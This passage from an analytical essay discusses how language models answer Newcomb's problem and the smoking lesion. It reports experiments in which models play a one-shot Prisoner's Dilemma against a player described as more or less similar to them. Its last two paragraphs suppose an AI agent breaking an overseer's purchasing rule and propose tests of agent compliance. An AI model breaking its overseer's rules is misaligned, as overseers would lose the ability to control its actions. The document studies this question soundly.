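Researchers can ask language models about these problems. In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models were more likely to choose one box if they were better at decision-theory questions in general. One-boxing also correlated with higher scores on a broad knowledge test and in a ranking based on users' preferences. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* summarizes that result and reports that models from early 2026, when asked similar questions, take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability.) According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Anthropic also found in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

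FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but a model could give both answers without following FDT. Its training data probably included many discussions of these problems, and it may be repeating the answers that appeared most often. For the same reason, the link between capability and one-boxing is weak evidence that one-boxing is correct. A more capable model may reason better, or it may just have absorbed more of what one-boxers have written, and there is no agreed answer to check it against.

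*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* goes beyond asking for opinions and has nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The models were told how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each gave ten answers per setting. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at the highest levels.

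In the researchers' simple model of this behaviour, a player considering another strategy assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stay put. Setting *b* to 0 gives ordinary game theory, in which each player takes the other's strategy as fixed, while setting it to 1 means the player treats the other as an exact copy. Suppose each player can give up 1 so that the other gets 2. Starting from mutual defection, a player that switches to cooperation gets 1 with probability *b* and −1 otherwise, so switching raises its expected payoff when *b* is above a half. With the much larger rewards in the twin version, *b* only has to exceed 0.001. The AI models adjusted to changes in the payoffs roughly as this theory predicts.

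The models' written reasoning also fits the theory fairly well. They mostly presented cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests. When the players were highly similar, up to 96% of the models' explanations used the argument that players who think alike will choose alike. The models that kept defecting tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice they couldn't affect, which is CDT's argument.

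Some other results are hard to reconcile with any of the three theories. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when they were told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Several models cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Random scores are no evidence that two players will choose alike, so models that respond to them may be reacting to the word "similarity".

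These choices also have no consequences for the model, and a model that cooperates in a described game may act differently when working as an agent with tools, instructions and a task to finish. A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem doesn't determine how it would treat an overseer either. A model that favours one-boxing in discussion might still break the purchasing rule because it never notices that the situations are alike, while one that defends two-boxing might keep the rule because its developers trained it to follow rules.

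Researchers could learn more from an agent's conduct by giving it a real task and an overseer who actually forecasts its behaviour, then varying the overseer's accuracy. With the payoffs of the purchasing example, an agent that follows EDT or FDT should comply when it knows she is right 90% of the time, but not when it knows she is right only 51% of the time. An agent that complies in both cases may be very good to deploy, but its compliance is not evidence that it follows either theory.
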